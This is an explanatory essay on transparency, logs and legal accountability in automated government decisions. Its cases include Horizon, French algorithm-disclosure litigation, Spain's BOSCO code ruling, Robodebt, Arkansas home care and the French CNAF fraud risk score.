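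In 2019 the High Court examined the Horizon system in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 subpostmasters. The judgment, in a copy published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), records that Fujitsu's support staff had much wider access than intended. It also describes many hundreds of internal fault records, which show that these staff often took months to investigate problems subpostmasters had reported. The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, had counted subpostmasters' checks of their own accounts among Horizon's most important safeguards. The judge rejected this. A subpostmaster might notice a payment that appeared twice, but many bugs had less obvious effects, and neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office generally told subpostmasters which bugs existed.

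The judge was equally unimpressed by the process for correcting accounts. Of the corrections that subpostmasters disputed for one client, the bank Santander, 77% were upheld. Worden took this as a sign that the process worked well, but the judge pointed out that almost one in four of the disputed corrections had been wrong. The Post Office's witnesses said it did not keep such figures for the process as a whole.

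### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the repeal. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

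In the subpostmasters' cases, the Post Office held that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable, while defendants who blamed the system could not prove their case. The inquiry has concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew Horizon could make errors.

Parliament overturned the Horizon convictions by law in 2024. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that the government had quashed 611 of them under that Act, and had paid claimants about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption itself. BCS, the professional body for computing,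 answered that the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose, as Computer Weekly reported, but the judge in the Horizon trial saw no simple replacement. The consultation has closed, and there is no sign that the government has changed the presumption.

If the presumption were reversed, anyone relying on a log would have to show that the system behind it works. Requiring prosecutors to do this for every text message would slow down trials, so the ministry is considering whether to treat text messages differently from records that software generates itself. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry also says that no change to the presumption could protect defendants from a party that misleads the court.

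Older cases support that caution. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting three appeals against convictions based on software that preceded Horizon, and that a review body is examining about 30 more. If these convictions date from before 2000, as the age of the software suggests, prosecutors obtained them while section 69 still required proof that the computer was working. Members of Parliament worry that some of the people affected will be overlooked because records are incomplete.

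## What people outside the agency get to see

Outsiders can check only what an agency discloses. At the least, the agency can tell people that it used a program in a decision. It can also release the general rules, the trace of one person's case, the program's source code, or data on many cases. Each of these reveals different mistakes. The home seller needs her own trace to find a wrong day count. The researchers who found a missing exception in France's benefits simulator needed its source code, because no trace would have shown it. Anyone who suspects that a model singles out foreigners needs data on many people, including those it did not flag.

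### What French law grants

French law provides for most of these, but not for everyone:

| What the agency discloses | To the person affected | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an algorithm took part | On the decision itself | Indirectly, through the published rules |
| General rules | On request | Online, for the main algorithms |
| Trace of one case | On request | No |
| Source code | On request | On request |
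| Data | Her own | Only in anonymous form |

An agency can refuse if disclosure would reveal a secret that the law protects. Audit selection escapes most of these duties for that reason.

The notice exists because the Senate insisted on it. When parliament debated the law in 2016, the government wanted to let each agency decide whether to tell people it had used an algorithm. Senators feared that a right to ask for the rules would be worthless to people who did not know a program was involved. Since July 2020, a decision that a program makes alone has been void if it lacks the notice.

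In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question to the government from December 2020, Forteza complained that tax bills still seemed to lack the notice and asked whether the bills were valid. The ministry replied that bills had carried the notice since 2019, but did not address their validity. It added that the tax authority's published source code also covered corporation tax.

### Fourteen requests and one disclosure

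*L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how these rights work in practice. In 2023 the research team, at a university in Créteil, near Paris, sent formal requests about 14 algorithms that public bodies and private firms used. The simplest ran a metro turnstile, and one of the most complex estimated the risk of tax fraud. Depending on the case, the team asked for the algorithm's logic, rules, source code or several of these.

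Six of the 14 requests received a substantive answer, and five of those answers were refusals. The sixth, from the public employment service Pôle emploi, provided the source code of a program that decides which jobseekers' emails staff should read first. The sample is small and includes private firms, so it does not give a reliable response rate for government. But a taxpayer who knew less law than these researchers would probably not have done better.

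The team also wanted to study how often people obtain source code after a refusal. Anyone whose request a public body refuses must complain to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, before going to court. CADA could not supply a full set of its opinions because it had neither the software nor the staff to anonymise them. One of the researchers complained to CADA about this. In January 2024 the commission gave itself a year to hand over the older opinions, but it missed the deadline. The team found only two relevant court judgments on source code in more than two years.

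Between June 2022 and August 2024, French administrative courts issued 163 rulings in cases where someone had relied on the article that contains the duty to give notice. All but two concerned social benefits, and most of those began when an agency demanded money back. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, who had worked in technology law before turning to benefits, represented the claimant in 90% of the cases.

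In one case, decided in December 2022, the administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise held that the missing notice made a demand for repayment of housing benefit unlawful. The courts otherwise rejected this argument, though they were not generally hostile to these claimants. The study's table of cases shows that about 40% of them won at least partly on some other ground.

### How the courts separated selection from the decision

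The claimants suspected that a risk score had picked their files for checking. The law requires a notice on any individual decision taken "on the basis of" an algorithm. The courts considered the notice irrelevant even if a score had prompted the check, because the decision was based on the findings of a sworn officer who then examined the file and concluded that the claimant owed money.

Ducros and colleagues object that this splits a single process in two, because without the score there would have been no check, and without the check no demand for money. The courts have a point about the amount, since a claimant who received 1,000 euros too much owes the same sum whether a model or a neighbour's letter prompted the check. But separating the two steps leaves her selection for the check unreviewed, because the agency never sends her a decision about it.

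Some courts gave further reasons. Eight rulings required the algorithm to be the sole basis of the decision, which the article does not. Five others accepted that an algorithm could be part of the basis, including one from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In five cases, the court faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played any role. Only the agency could have known whether one had, and French administrative courts do not normally ask one side for evidence that only the other side holds.

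Another 37 rulings treated the notice as a formality that helps people ask for the rules, and found that omitting it does not make the decision unlawful. The legislative history partly explains this. In 2018 a Senate committee proposed that any decision without the required notice should be void. The government accepted the penalty but put it in a different statute, which covers only fully automated decisions. A partly automated decision still requires a notice, but no statute states what happens if it is missing.

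Claimants might do better to challenge the selection directly. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it affects a person significantly. Ducros and colleagues suggest that a French claimant could try the same argument about a fraud score. The argument might fail, because a low credit score can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, while a high fraud score only leads an official to open a file.

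Only one of the 163 rulings concerned refused documents, so the rulings show little about what happens when somebody asks for an algorithm's rules, is refused and sues. Hardly any claimants took their cases further. In benefits disputes of this kind, they can go only to the Conseil d'État, where legal aid is hard to get.

### Four of 23 Australian agencies

Staff of Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, to see whether the agencies disclosed doing so. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four did in October 2025: the tax office, the benefits agency Services Australia, and the departments for veterans and health. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy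 on automated decisions.

Some of the agencies that disclosed no automation may have had none to disclose, since an agency with the authority to automate a decision does not have to use it. The review covered only public documents, so it could not establish whether this was the case. But at least one agency's public statement was misleading. A regulator had stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been literally true, because a fee calculator may not count as AI. The commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. The commissioner also recommended that they publish their policies and a list of the decisions they automate, with examples.

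The four agencies differed in how much they explained. The tax office gave a worked example about franking credits, which shareholders receive for tax a company has already paid. The veterans' department listed the services that might use automation and the laws that allow it.

An amendment to Australian privacy law also requires privacy policies to state whether programs make decisions that significantly affect people. The Attorney-General's Department is developing a federal framework meant to add further transparency duties and safeguards. Because a privacy policy is the same for everyone, a claimant who reads that a program may have decided her case still has to ask for the trace of her own case.

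### The code behind Spain's electricity discount

In Spain the dispute was about the source code of BOSCO, a government program used to check whether applicants qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poorer households. The electricity company enters an applicant's details in BOSCO, which returns a green or a red flag that the company must follow. A red flag comes with no reasons unless the program could not complete the check. Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, believed that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required a consent from large families that the rules did not.

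In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code. Civio's case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, lists a functional analysis and a set of use cases that the ministry provided. Two courts upheld the refusal to release the code, but in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned both judgments (*Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*) and ordered the government to give Civio access.

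The court accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and the state had written this program to perform a public duty, not to compete in a market. The government could reduce the remaining risk by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or use it only for checking.

A government official had warned that attackers could study the code, find an unknown flaw and use it to reach data on applicants' disabilities or their experience of domestic violence. The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure increased the risk. But it held that all source code carries this risk, so refusing access on that ground without weighing the case for disclosure would abolish the right of access to code. The code contained no personal data. The judges added that outside scrutiny can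 uncover flaws early, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The government argued that a description of BOSCO's functions was enough. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, because only the code allows someone to check in detail whether the program follows the law. A specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build. If they left a rule for widows out of the code by mistake, the program could wrongly refuse widows even though the specification was correct.

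The ruling supports access to the code of programs that make assessments with written rules. It would be less useful for getting access to a secret fraud model. The judges relied heavily on the fact that BOSCO decides alone on a social right of vulnerable people. Spanish law also permits secrecy to protect inspections. The lower court had cited that ground without explaining how it applied to BOSCO, so the Supreme Court dismissed it. A tax authority could make a much better case for keeping its audit selection method secret.

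### Whether the British tax authority uses AI

Thomas Elsbury advises British companies on tax relief for research and development. He suspected that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was using language models to write letters questioning his clients' claims. In December 2023 he asked what models the HMRC team used, for what purposes, and how it protected the companies' technical secrets.

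HMRC confirmed that it held the requested information but refused to release it, saying disclosure could harm tax collection. It repeated this position after an internal review and sent the requester links to published government material on generative AI, according to the decision notice from the regulator, the ICO. During the ICO's investigation, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held any of the information. The ICO accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty would deter fraudsters.

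The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) reversed that decision. The judges compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a "genie back in its bottle", since it had already confirmed twice that it held the information. They also found that HMRC had argued that an answer would lead to more fraud but had provided no evidence. HMRC's silence could also do harm, because companies that distrusted the letters might give up legitimate claims. Elsbury knew of small businesses that had repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000 rather than argue.

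The tribunal also found that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, but the evidence was weak. Elsbury had pointed to American spellings, em dashes and letters that did not fit the facts of the claim, all of which a hurried official could produce without AI. Nobody challenged him, because the regulator, the only other party, did not attend.

After 20 months, Elsbury had won an order requiring HMRC to state whether it held information about its use of AI in R&D claims, and then either release it or refuse again with reasons. Ross Martin's *Court tells HMRC to disclose AI use in R&D claims* gives the deadline as 18 September 2025, but overstates the ruling by describing it as an order to reveal if and when HMRC used AI. Other companies could not look up where HMRC used AI either, because there was no public list. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) reported this, and also that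 HMRC's internal checklists for developing such systems were unpublished.

### Two Dutch rulings

Dutch courts have demanded transparency in both assessment and selection. In 2018 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on a dispute over a home's property tax value, which a municipality had set with the help of a computer model. The court held that when an owner wants to check such a value, the authority must let her inspect the model's data, choices and assumptions. Otherwise she would have to dispute the output of a black box that only the authority can examine. With this access, she sees more than the general rules and can dispute the particular figures behind her own valuation.

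The other ruling concerned SyRI, a system that linked data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. According to Guglyuvatyy (2025), in *Balancing innovation and integrity*, the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the system violated the right to privacy because it was unclear how it generated its risk profiles. Hadwick, in *Breaking the Fiscal Omerta*, writes that the court considered transparency essential to check whether the safeguards against discrimination were sufficient.

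The Hague court could examine selection, which the French courts had set aside, because the claimants included an association of human-rights lawyers and challenged the law behind SyRI instead of a decision about one person's benefits. The claimants did not have to show that a score had changed what someone owed.

### Confidentiality, trade secrets and security

Authorities have several reasons for secrecy, and most of them carry different weight for assessment and for selection.

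Taxpayer confidentiality is a good reason not to publish anyone's trace, but it is rarely a reason to withhold the trace of an assessment from the person assessed, because most of the facts in it are about her. The exceptions are facts about other people, such as a spouse's income. Such facts appear more often in explanations of why a taxpayer was selected for audit. The French tax authority's network analysis looks for taxpayers with close links to known fraudsters, so a full explanation might reveal to a shopkeeper that her supplier is under investigation. The authority could leave out the supplier and still give the shopkeeper the facts it holds about her.

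Trade secrets matter little when the state wrote the program, as in the BOSCO case. HMRC also generally develops its tools internally, according to Tax Adviser. If a private supplier owns an assessment program, its programming methods may be valuable, but the tax rates and thresholds in it come from public law. A supplier's selection model may be worth protecting, since the company could sell it to other authorities. Even then, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling prevents a company from blocking access to automated decisions just by claiming secrecy. An agency can also insist, before it signs the contract, on the right to show the model to courts and auditors.

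The security argument against publishing code is the same whether a system calculates a tax or a risk score, because attackers target the system itself. The argument applies mainly to the code that handles passwords and connects to databases. An agency can separate that code from the code that applies the law and publish only the code that applies the law. But if it separates them in the wrong place, outsiders can't reproduce a result from the published part, as happened with the French income tax.

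### The fear that people will game the rules

The argument that people will exploit the rules is weak for assessment, because people are supposed to know the rules and act on them. Guglyuvatyy points out that taxpayers may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less. A claimant who knows the income limit for a benefit could lie about her income, but that limit is already in the statute.

The case for secrecy is stronger for rules that select whom to check. If a tax office checks every business whose expenses exceed 40% of turnover, a restaurant owner who knows this can claim 39%. Hadwick nevertheless calls the fear of such gaming illegitimate. He argues that risk indicators describe objective characteristics, and that changing all of them would cause sudden jumps that look suspicious. Many authorities use dozens of indicators and update them continually. They also receive enough information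 from third parties to complete the tax returns of more than 95% of taxpayers. Cheating the whole system would therefore cost more than paying the tax.

These replies work for an employee whose employer reports her salary, and for indicators such as a company's age or industry. They work less well for the restaurant owner, because she reports her own expenses and cash takings, and a fall from 41% to 39% is not a sudden jump. An authority's case for secrecy is strongest when an indicator is a precise threshold on a figure that people report themselves.

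The case for secrecy gets weaker as the information gets more general. A restaurant owner could not evade a check by learning that the model uses expense figures from the past three years and ignores nationality. Few authorities disclose even this much. Hadwick found that tax administrations in at least 18 of the 27 EU countries used machine learning, all of them for risk scoring, but only four of those countries had a law that mentioned any of the systems. None had published a full list of its models. Agencies can disclose even the models they use to choose whom to check, as France's family benefits agency did when it published its risk score.

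HMRC argued that even disclosing whether it used language models on research claims could help fraudsters. It is hard to see how a yes or no could help them, and the tribunal found no evidence that it could.

### Showing the model only to a judge or an auditor

An authority with a good reason to hide a threshold from the public can still show it to a judge. The German tax code forbids publishing details of risk management systems if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Hadwick reads the ban as covering court proceedings too, but the sentence he quotes mentions only publication, and letting a judge read a document in private is not publishing it.

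The British tribunal used a closed procedure for HMRC's arguments. The judges read documents that Elsbury could not see, and put part of their reasoning in a confidential annex. He received only a summary. This protects the confidential material, but the claimant, who knows most about the case, cannot reply to what the judges have read. Elsbury won anyway, but a claimant with a weaker case could lose because of a factual mistake in the closed documents that she would have spotted at once.

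Hadwick proposes that authorities let litigants test a model without seeing inside it. A taxpayer who suspects discrimination could submit her own data, change her nationality and see whether the score changes. He is too optimistic in calling this costless. The authority would have to limit the number of tests, because anyone who can run thousands can find the thresholds. The court would also need assurance that the test version is the one that scored the taxpayer, and that it does not behave differently when it detects a test. A court-appointed expert could run the tests on the taxpayer's behalf, which would at least solve the threshold problem.

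Official auditors can see far more than one case. Guglyuvatyy reports that when Australia's national auditor examined the tax office's AI, it found that 74% of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. Taxpayers could not have discovered this from their own files, and the auditor could publish it without revealing any risk indicators. Auditors can also compare the people a model flagged with those it did not, which taxpayers cannot do because of confidentiality. Cryptographic proofs could let the public check some of this without trusting the auditor, although they are still slow for large models.

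An audit may come years after a decision, and its findings do not settle anyone's appeal. A taxpayer who believes a model chose her because of her nationality still needs a court willing to examine how the authority selected her.

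## What an accurate, published log leaves out

An agency's decisions may be unlawful, poorly suited to people's circumstances or far more burdensome for one group than another, even if the agency publishes its rules, gives everyone a complete log of their own case and can prove that nobody has altered it. A log records how a program applied its rules to one person, so evidence of these problems has to come from elsewhere.

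### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a rule that anyone could check by hand. It compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the scheme recalculated the benefit from average fortnightly income.

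In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully declares no income and receives a benefit of $500, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100. The program averages her yearly income to $1,000 a fortnight, at which she would have received only $50. It therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. The yearly income and the arithmetic in the log are correct, but she owes nothing.

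The benefit a person was entitled to depended on what they earned in each fortnight, which an average cannot show. It took years to establish this publicly. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation, but the public learned of their advice only through the royal commission. From 2017, members of a review tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the agency kept averaging without appealing the decisions.

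In November 2019 the government conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. The court declared that the agency had no material that could show she owed the money. When the same court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them.

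Recording the legal basis of each debt might not have exposed the problem, because the agency had a legal power to recover overpayments and could have cited a real provision in every log. Somebody had to read that provision and conclude that it did not cover debts the agency had only estimated. The 2014 advice and the tribunal's decisions contained that conclusion, and if either had been public in 2017, other recipients could have relied on it.

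### The home-care program in Arkansas

Programmers can make mistakes when they turn a lawful rule into code. In 2016 Arkansas changed how it set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system they asked a long list of questions, and a program used the answers to sort each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. No one could tell from the cut alone whether the rule was harsh or the program was wrong.

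Legal aid lawyers sued the state on behalf of people who had lost hours, and errors in the program came out during the case. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them.

An accurate log for one of these people would have listed her answers, her group and her hours, all consistent with the program. A reader would have needed a separate statement of what the program should do, such as the designers' specification or test cases with known answers, to notice the error. Rewriting the rules in new code can also reveal such errors, as it did with the French benefits simulator. Arkansas explained its calculations only when a lawsuit forced it to.

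In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new method. Correcting the system's coding errors would not have prevented the ruling.

### An assessment that nobody could override

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, the aged-care program that assessors cannot override, has drawn complaints that its results do not always suit the person being assessed. When the scheme began, the level the tool set determined a person's funding for help at home, which ranged from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

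Suppose two widowers give identical answers and get the same level, but the assessor can see that one of them is too proud to admit how often he falls. If no question on the form captures this, his log will contain his answers and the level that correctly follows from them, but not the assessor's opinion that the level is too low.

The 834 requests for internal review show that many people were unhappy with their result, but not how often the tool was wrong. Estimating that would require the number of assessments, the outcomes of the reviews and some idea of how many people accepted a poor result because they were too ill to challenge it.

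A better test would be to ask assessors to write down the level they would choose before the program shows its own. If they disagreed with the program mostly about people with dementia, for instance, the rule would probably be at fault. If their disagreements followed no pattern, the assessors might be inconsistent, and inconsistency is a common reason for introducing such a tool.

The Senate's vote to allow overrides does not change the law by itself. If assessors regain this power, some of the inconsistency will return. But if they record their reasons for each override, those records would also be evidence of where the rule fits badly.

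### Three hundred households and sixty

Unequal treatment of groups is harder to find, because it can exist even if every decision looks reasonable. Suppose an agency checks every household whose income changed at least three times in the past year. The criterion seems lawful, since changing incomes are hard to report correctly, and every household the agency selects meets it. In group A, where many people have temporary jobs, 300 of 1,000 households meet the criterion, compared with only 60 of 1,000 in group B.

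Each selected household's log contains the same entry, which states that the agency opened a check because the household's income changed three times. Households in group A are five times as likely to be checked, but a reader can't learn this from any single log because it requires a comparison with the other 1,999 households.

The fivefold difference does not settle whether the rule is fair. Suppose 30% of the checks in each group find an overpayment:

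| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks | 300 | 60 |
| Checks that find an overpayment | 90 | 18 |
| Checks that find none | 210 | 42 |

The agency can argue that it treats the groups alike, since a check is equally likely to find something in either group. People in group A can reply that 210 of their households went through a check that found nothing, compared with 42 in group B. Both are right. Members of the ethics committee at CNAF, the French family benefits fund, made the general point in *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them.

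### The French family benefits score

The fund, CNAF, faces this choice on a large scale. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, and every month a program gives each household a risk score. Inspectors use a list of files, sorted with the highest scores first, to help decide whom to check.

CNAF introduced a new scoring model in January 2026 and, for the first time, published the source code of the version in use. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model, which estimates the risk that a household has received at least 600 euros too much over at least six months. CNAF fitted it to 12,000 files that it had selected at random and checked, of which 18% contained such an overpayment. The random selection is a strength because a model fitted to past targeted checks would partly reflect whom inspectors used to suspect.

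The model is a logistic regression whose weights stay fixed for several years. It has two versions because France began pre-filling claimants' quarterly income declarations nationwide in March 2025, which should prevent many mistakes. The version for earlier months has 17 variables, and the version for later months has 11. A household's score combines the two according to how many of the past 24 months each covers. From March 2027, only the 11-variable version will remain.

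The table lists some of that version's weights, which are odds ratios. Each is the factor by which a household characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment, compared with a reference household that is otherwise the same.

| Household's situation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards, by more than 150 euros a month on average, without verification | 2.9 |
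| Receives more than 1,400 euros a month in benefits | 2.9 |
| Receives more than 250 euros a month in in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) | 2.6 |
| Has a child over 19 at home | 2.1 |
| Receives between 200 and 1,400 euros a month in benefits | 1.8 |
| Has self-employed work | 1.8 |
| Has a partner without work | 1.3 |
| Has two working partners | 0.8 |
| Has an income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 |
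| Has a guardian managing the file | 0.3 |

CNAF excluded sex, address and nationality from the start, along with records of earlier checks and of how often people log in or phone. It considered disability benefits but left them out because they did not improve the prediction enough.

Even published weights can be hard to interpret. In the version with 17 variables, declaring child maintenance multiplies the odds by 1.9, and so does declaring that one receives none. Both groups are compared with people who made no declaration about maintenance, so the weight probably reflects having to file quarterly declarations more than maintenance itself.

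### How lone parents reach the top of the list

Neither version has a variable for being a lone parent. Some 98% of lone parents fall into the reference category of the variable that describes the adults' work, so that variable leaves their odds unchanged.

In the version with 11 variables, a lone mother who earns about 80% of the minimum wage and receives 600 euros a month in benefits, including 270 euros of in-work benefit, has odds 1.8 × 2.6, or about 4.7, times those of the reference household. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive 150 euros in benefits have odds 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, times those of the reference household. The mother's odds are almost 15 times the couple's, although a log of her score would contain no entry for being a single mother.

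Anyone can do this calculation from the published weights, but the weights do not reveal how many lone mothers are in her position. That takes data on the recipients themselves. In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians compared different groups' shares of all recipients with their shares of the highest scores. The claimants' lawyer in a case against the fund, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en réplique*, quotes the study's results for the previous model, which dates from 2018:

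| Group | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Lone mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Households on the minimum income benefit (RSA) | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Households on in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Households with one adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |

The new model has barely changed the result for lone parents. They make up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the version for earlier months and 40% in the other, according to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). The new model leaves out nationality, but a later brief, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, also cites the study as showing that recipients from outside the European Union are still overrepresented among the model's highest scores.

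The working group's minutes also contain the best evidence in the fund's favour. A long-running overpayment turned up in 31% of lone parents' files, compared with 18% of all files. Lone parents account for 27% of these overpayments, so their higher scores partly reflect a real difference in errors.

Ranking the files makes that difference larger. If a model used only whether someone was a lone parent, every lone parent would score higher than everyone else. Since lone parents are 16% of recipients, they would fill the entire top 5%. A real model uses many other facts, so the effect is weaker but works the same way.

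CNAF expects lone parents to make up a smaller share of the households it checks as it checks more of them, falling from about 50% if it checks 1% of households to 40% to 43% if it checks 5%. Checking 5% would spread the checks more evenly, but CNAF would also check at least 276,000 lone parents instead of 69,000.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, led by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État in October 2024. They had asked CNAF to abandon it and received no answer, which counts as a refusal under French law. Ten more organisations have since joined them, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026).

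CNAF argues that it cannot avoid using people's economic situation, because most of its benefits depend on income and the riskiest ones depend on it most. It says the checks have a legitimate purpose, since they correct errors in both directions, and that targeting is necessary because it has few inspectors. It also points out that some very poor households are checked less often under the score than they would be under random selection, because people with no income have little to misreport.

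CNAF stresses in its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), that fewer than 1% of its checks come from the score. That is true as a share of all 31.5 million checks in 2024, but 92% of those were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. Of the on-site checks, in which an inspector can visit the home and question neighbours, 46% came from the score.

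The parties also disagree about how much the score determines who is checked. CNAF cites as proof that people make the decision that, under the previous model, inspectors had not checked 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more within a year. The claimants reply that the likelihood of a check rose with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for the highest. The working group's minutes support the claimants, recording that inspectors check almost every file in the top 1%. If the score largely determines who is checked, the claimants have a better chance of persuading the court that it counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, the argument Ducros and colleagues suggested.

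Their main argument is indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. French law prohibits discrimination based on sex, family situation and economic vulnerability, among other grounds. Once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify the practice. CNAF contends that this requirement does not apply when the claimants are organisations that represent no identified victim. The claimants cite European judgments that applied it in such cases.

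They also argue that the complexity of benefits law cannot justify checking poor people more often, because the state wrote that law. This is a serious point about who should bear the burden of complicated rules, but it does not refute the fund's finding that the errors are more common among lone parents.

A second argument, direct discrimination, goes further. The claimants accept that CNAF may use income and family composition to calculate benefits, but object to using any such fact to raise a risk score. On this view, almost every risk score for an income-related benefit would be unlawful. The claimants would accept that result, since they propose random checks or checks based on fraud patterns that people have identified.

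The Defender of Rights, France's independent equality and ombuds institution, gave its opinion to the court in October 2025. The institution found that CNAF had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes the institution as saying that a presumption of indirect discrimination seems established. La Quadrature du Net describes the opinion as confirming serious discrimination, but CNAF can still rebut the presumption.

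The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The claimants have asked it to annul CNAF's refusal or, failing that, to end the scoring with effect from 1 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net also wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

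Much may depend on whether CNAF could find enough errors in a less unequal way. The working group's minutes describe random selection as the only alternative to using economic variables, and an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale proposes random selection for cases with no sign of fraud. If the 166,000 score-based checks made in 2024 had been random, about 18% of them, or roughly 30,000, would have found a large overpayment. CNAF plans to compare the new model's results with those of a random draw, which will show how much the targeting gains. It could also test a compromise, such as drawing files at random from the top fifth of scores.

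### What it takes to compare many logs

Enough logs, taken together, reveal how a system treats groups, as CNAF's study shows. But such a study needs data that individual logs often lack.

The comparison requires records of the households the program did not select, since the 60 and the 300 can't be interpreted without the thousands they were drawn from. It also requires knowing each household's group. CNAF could compare nationalities because it records nationality to pay benefits, even though the new model does not use it. An agency that had removed nationality from all its files for fairness could not make this comparison. French public bodies generally do not record ethnic origin, so a similar study of ethnic groups would have to rely on rough substitutes.

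To judge whether a difference is justified, analysts have to link each score to the check that followed and its result. They also need random checks, because targeted ones reveal little about errors among people with low scores. CNAF makes 6,000 random checks a year, which is enough for large groups but not small ones.

The number of households an analyst needs to sample also depends on the size of the difference. Fifty households drawn at random from each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of 30% against 6%, but detecting a gap of 6% against 5% would take about 8,000 from each group.

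People outside the agency also have to see the results. The claimants obtained CNAF's study because the fund had given it to its ethics committee, on which some of them sit. Nobody could have derived the study's figures from the published code. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* (2026) reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that the fund has not released the data it used to fit the model. Publishing 12,000 households' files, even without names, would seriously breach their privacy, because an unusual combination of children, income and benefits can identify a family. The fund could instead publish tables by group and let independent researchers work with the files in a secure facility.

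CNAF has promised to monitor how often it checks people by family situation, sex, nationality, place of residence, economic situation, age and disability, and how often it checks students and self-employed people. It will also track how many high-scoring files inspectors leave unchecked. The measures it lists for these groups do not include how often a check finds an overpayment. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether checks on lone mothers find overpayments as often as checks on other people, or whether the model overestimates lone mothers' risk.

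### People who leave no log

Even taken together, an agency's logs cover only the people it dealt with. Members of CNAF's ethics committee suggested looking at people who escape checks because their scores are low. In the random sample, couples in which both partners work made up 24% of households, and 8% of those couples had a large overpayment. Applied to 13.8 million households, that is roughly 265,000 couples with large overpayments. Inspectors who follow the score mostly check other households, and the files of couples who were never checked would show no sign of an error.

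The model also searches only for overpayments, so underpaid households receive less attention. CNAF justifies this by saying that recipients or local offices correct 90% of underpayments within two years without such checks, but only 40% of overpayments. However, a quarter of the money that its checks correct goes to recipients, so an underpaid household that the model doesn't select may miss out on money it is owed.

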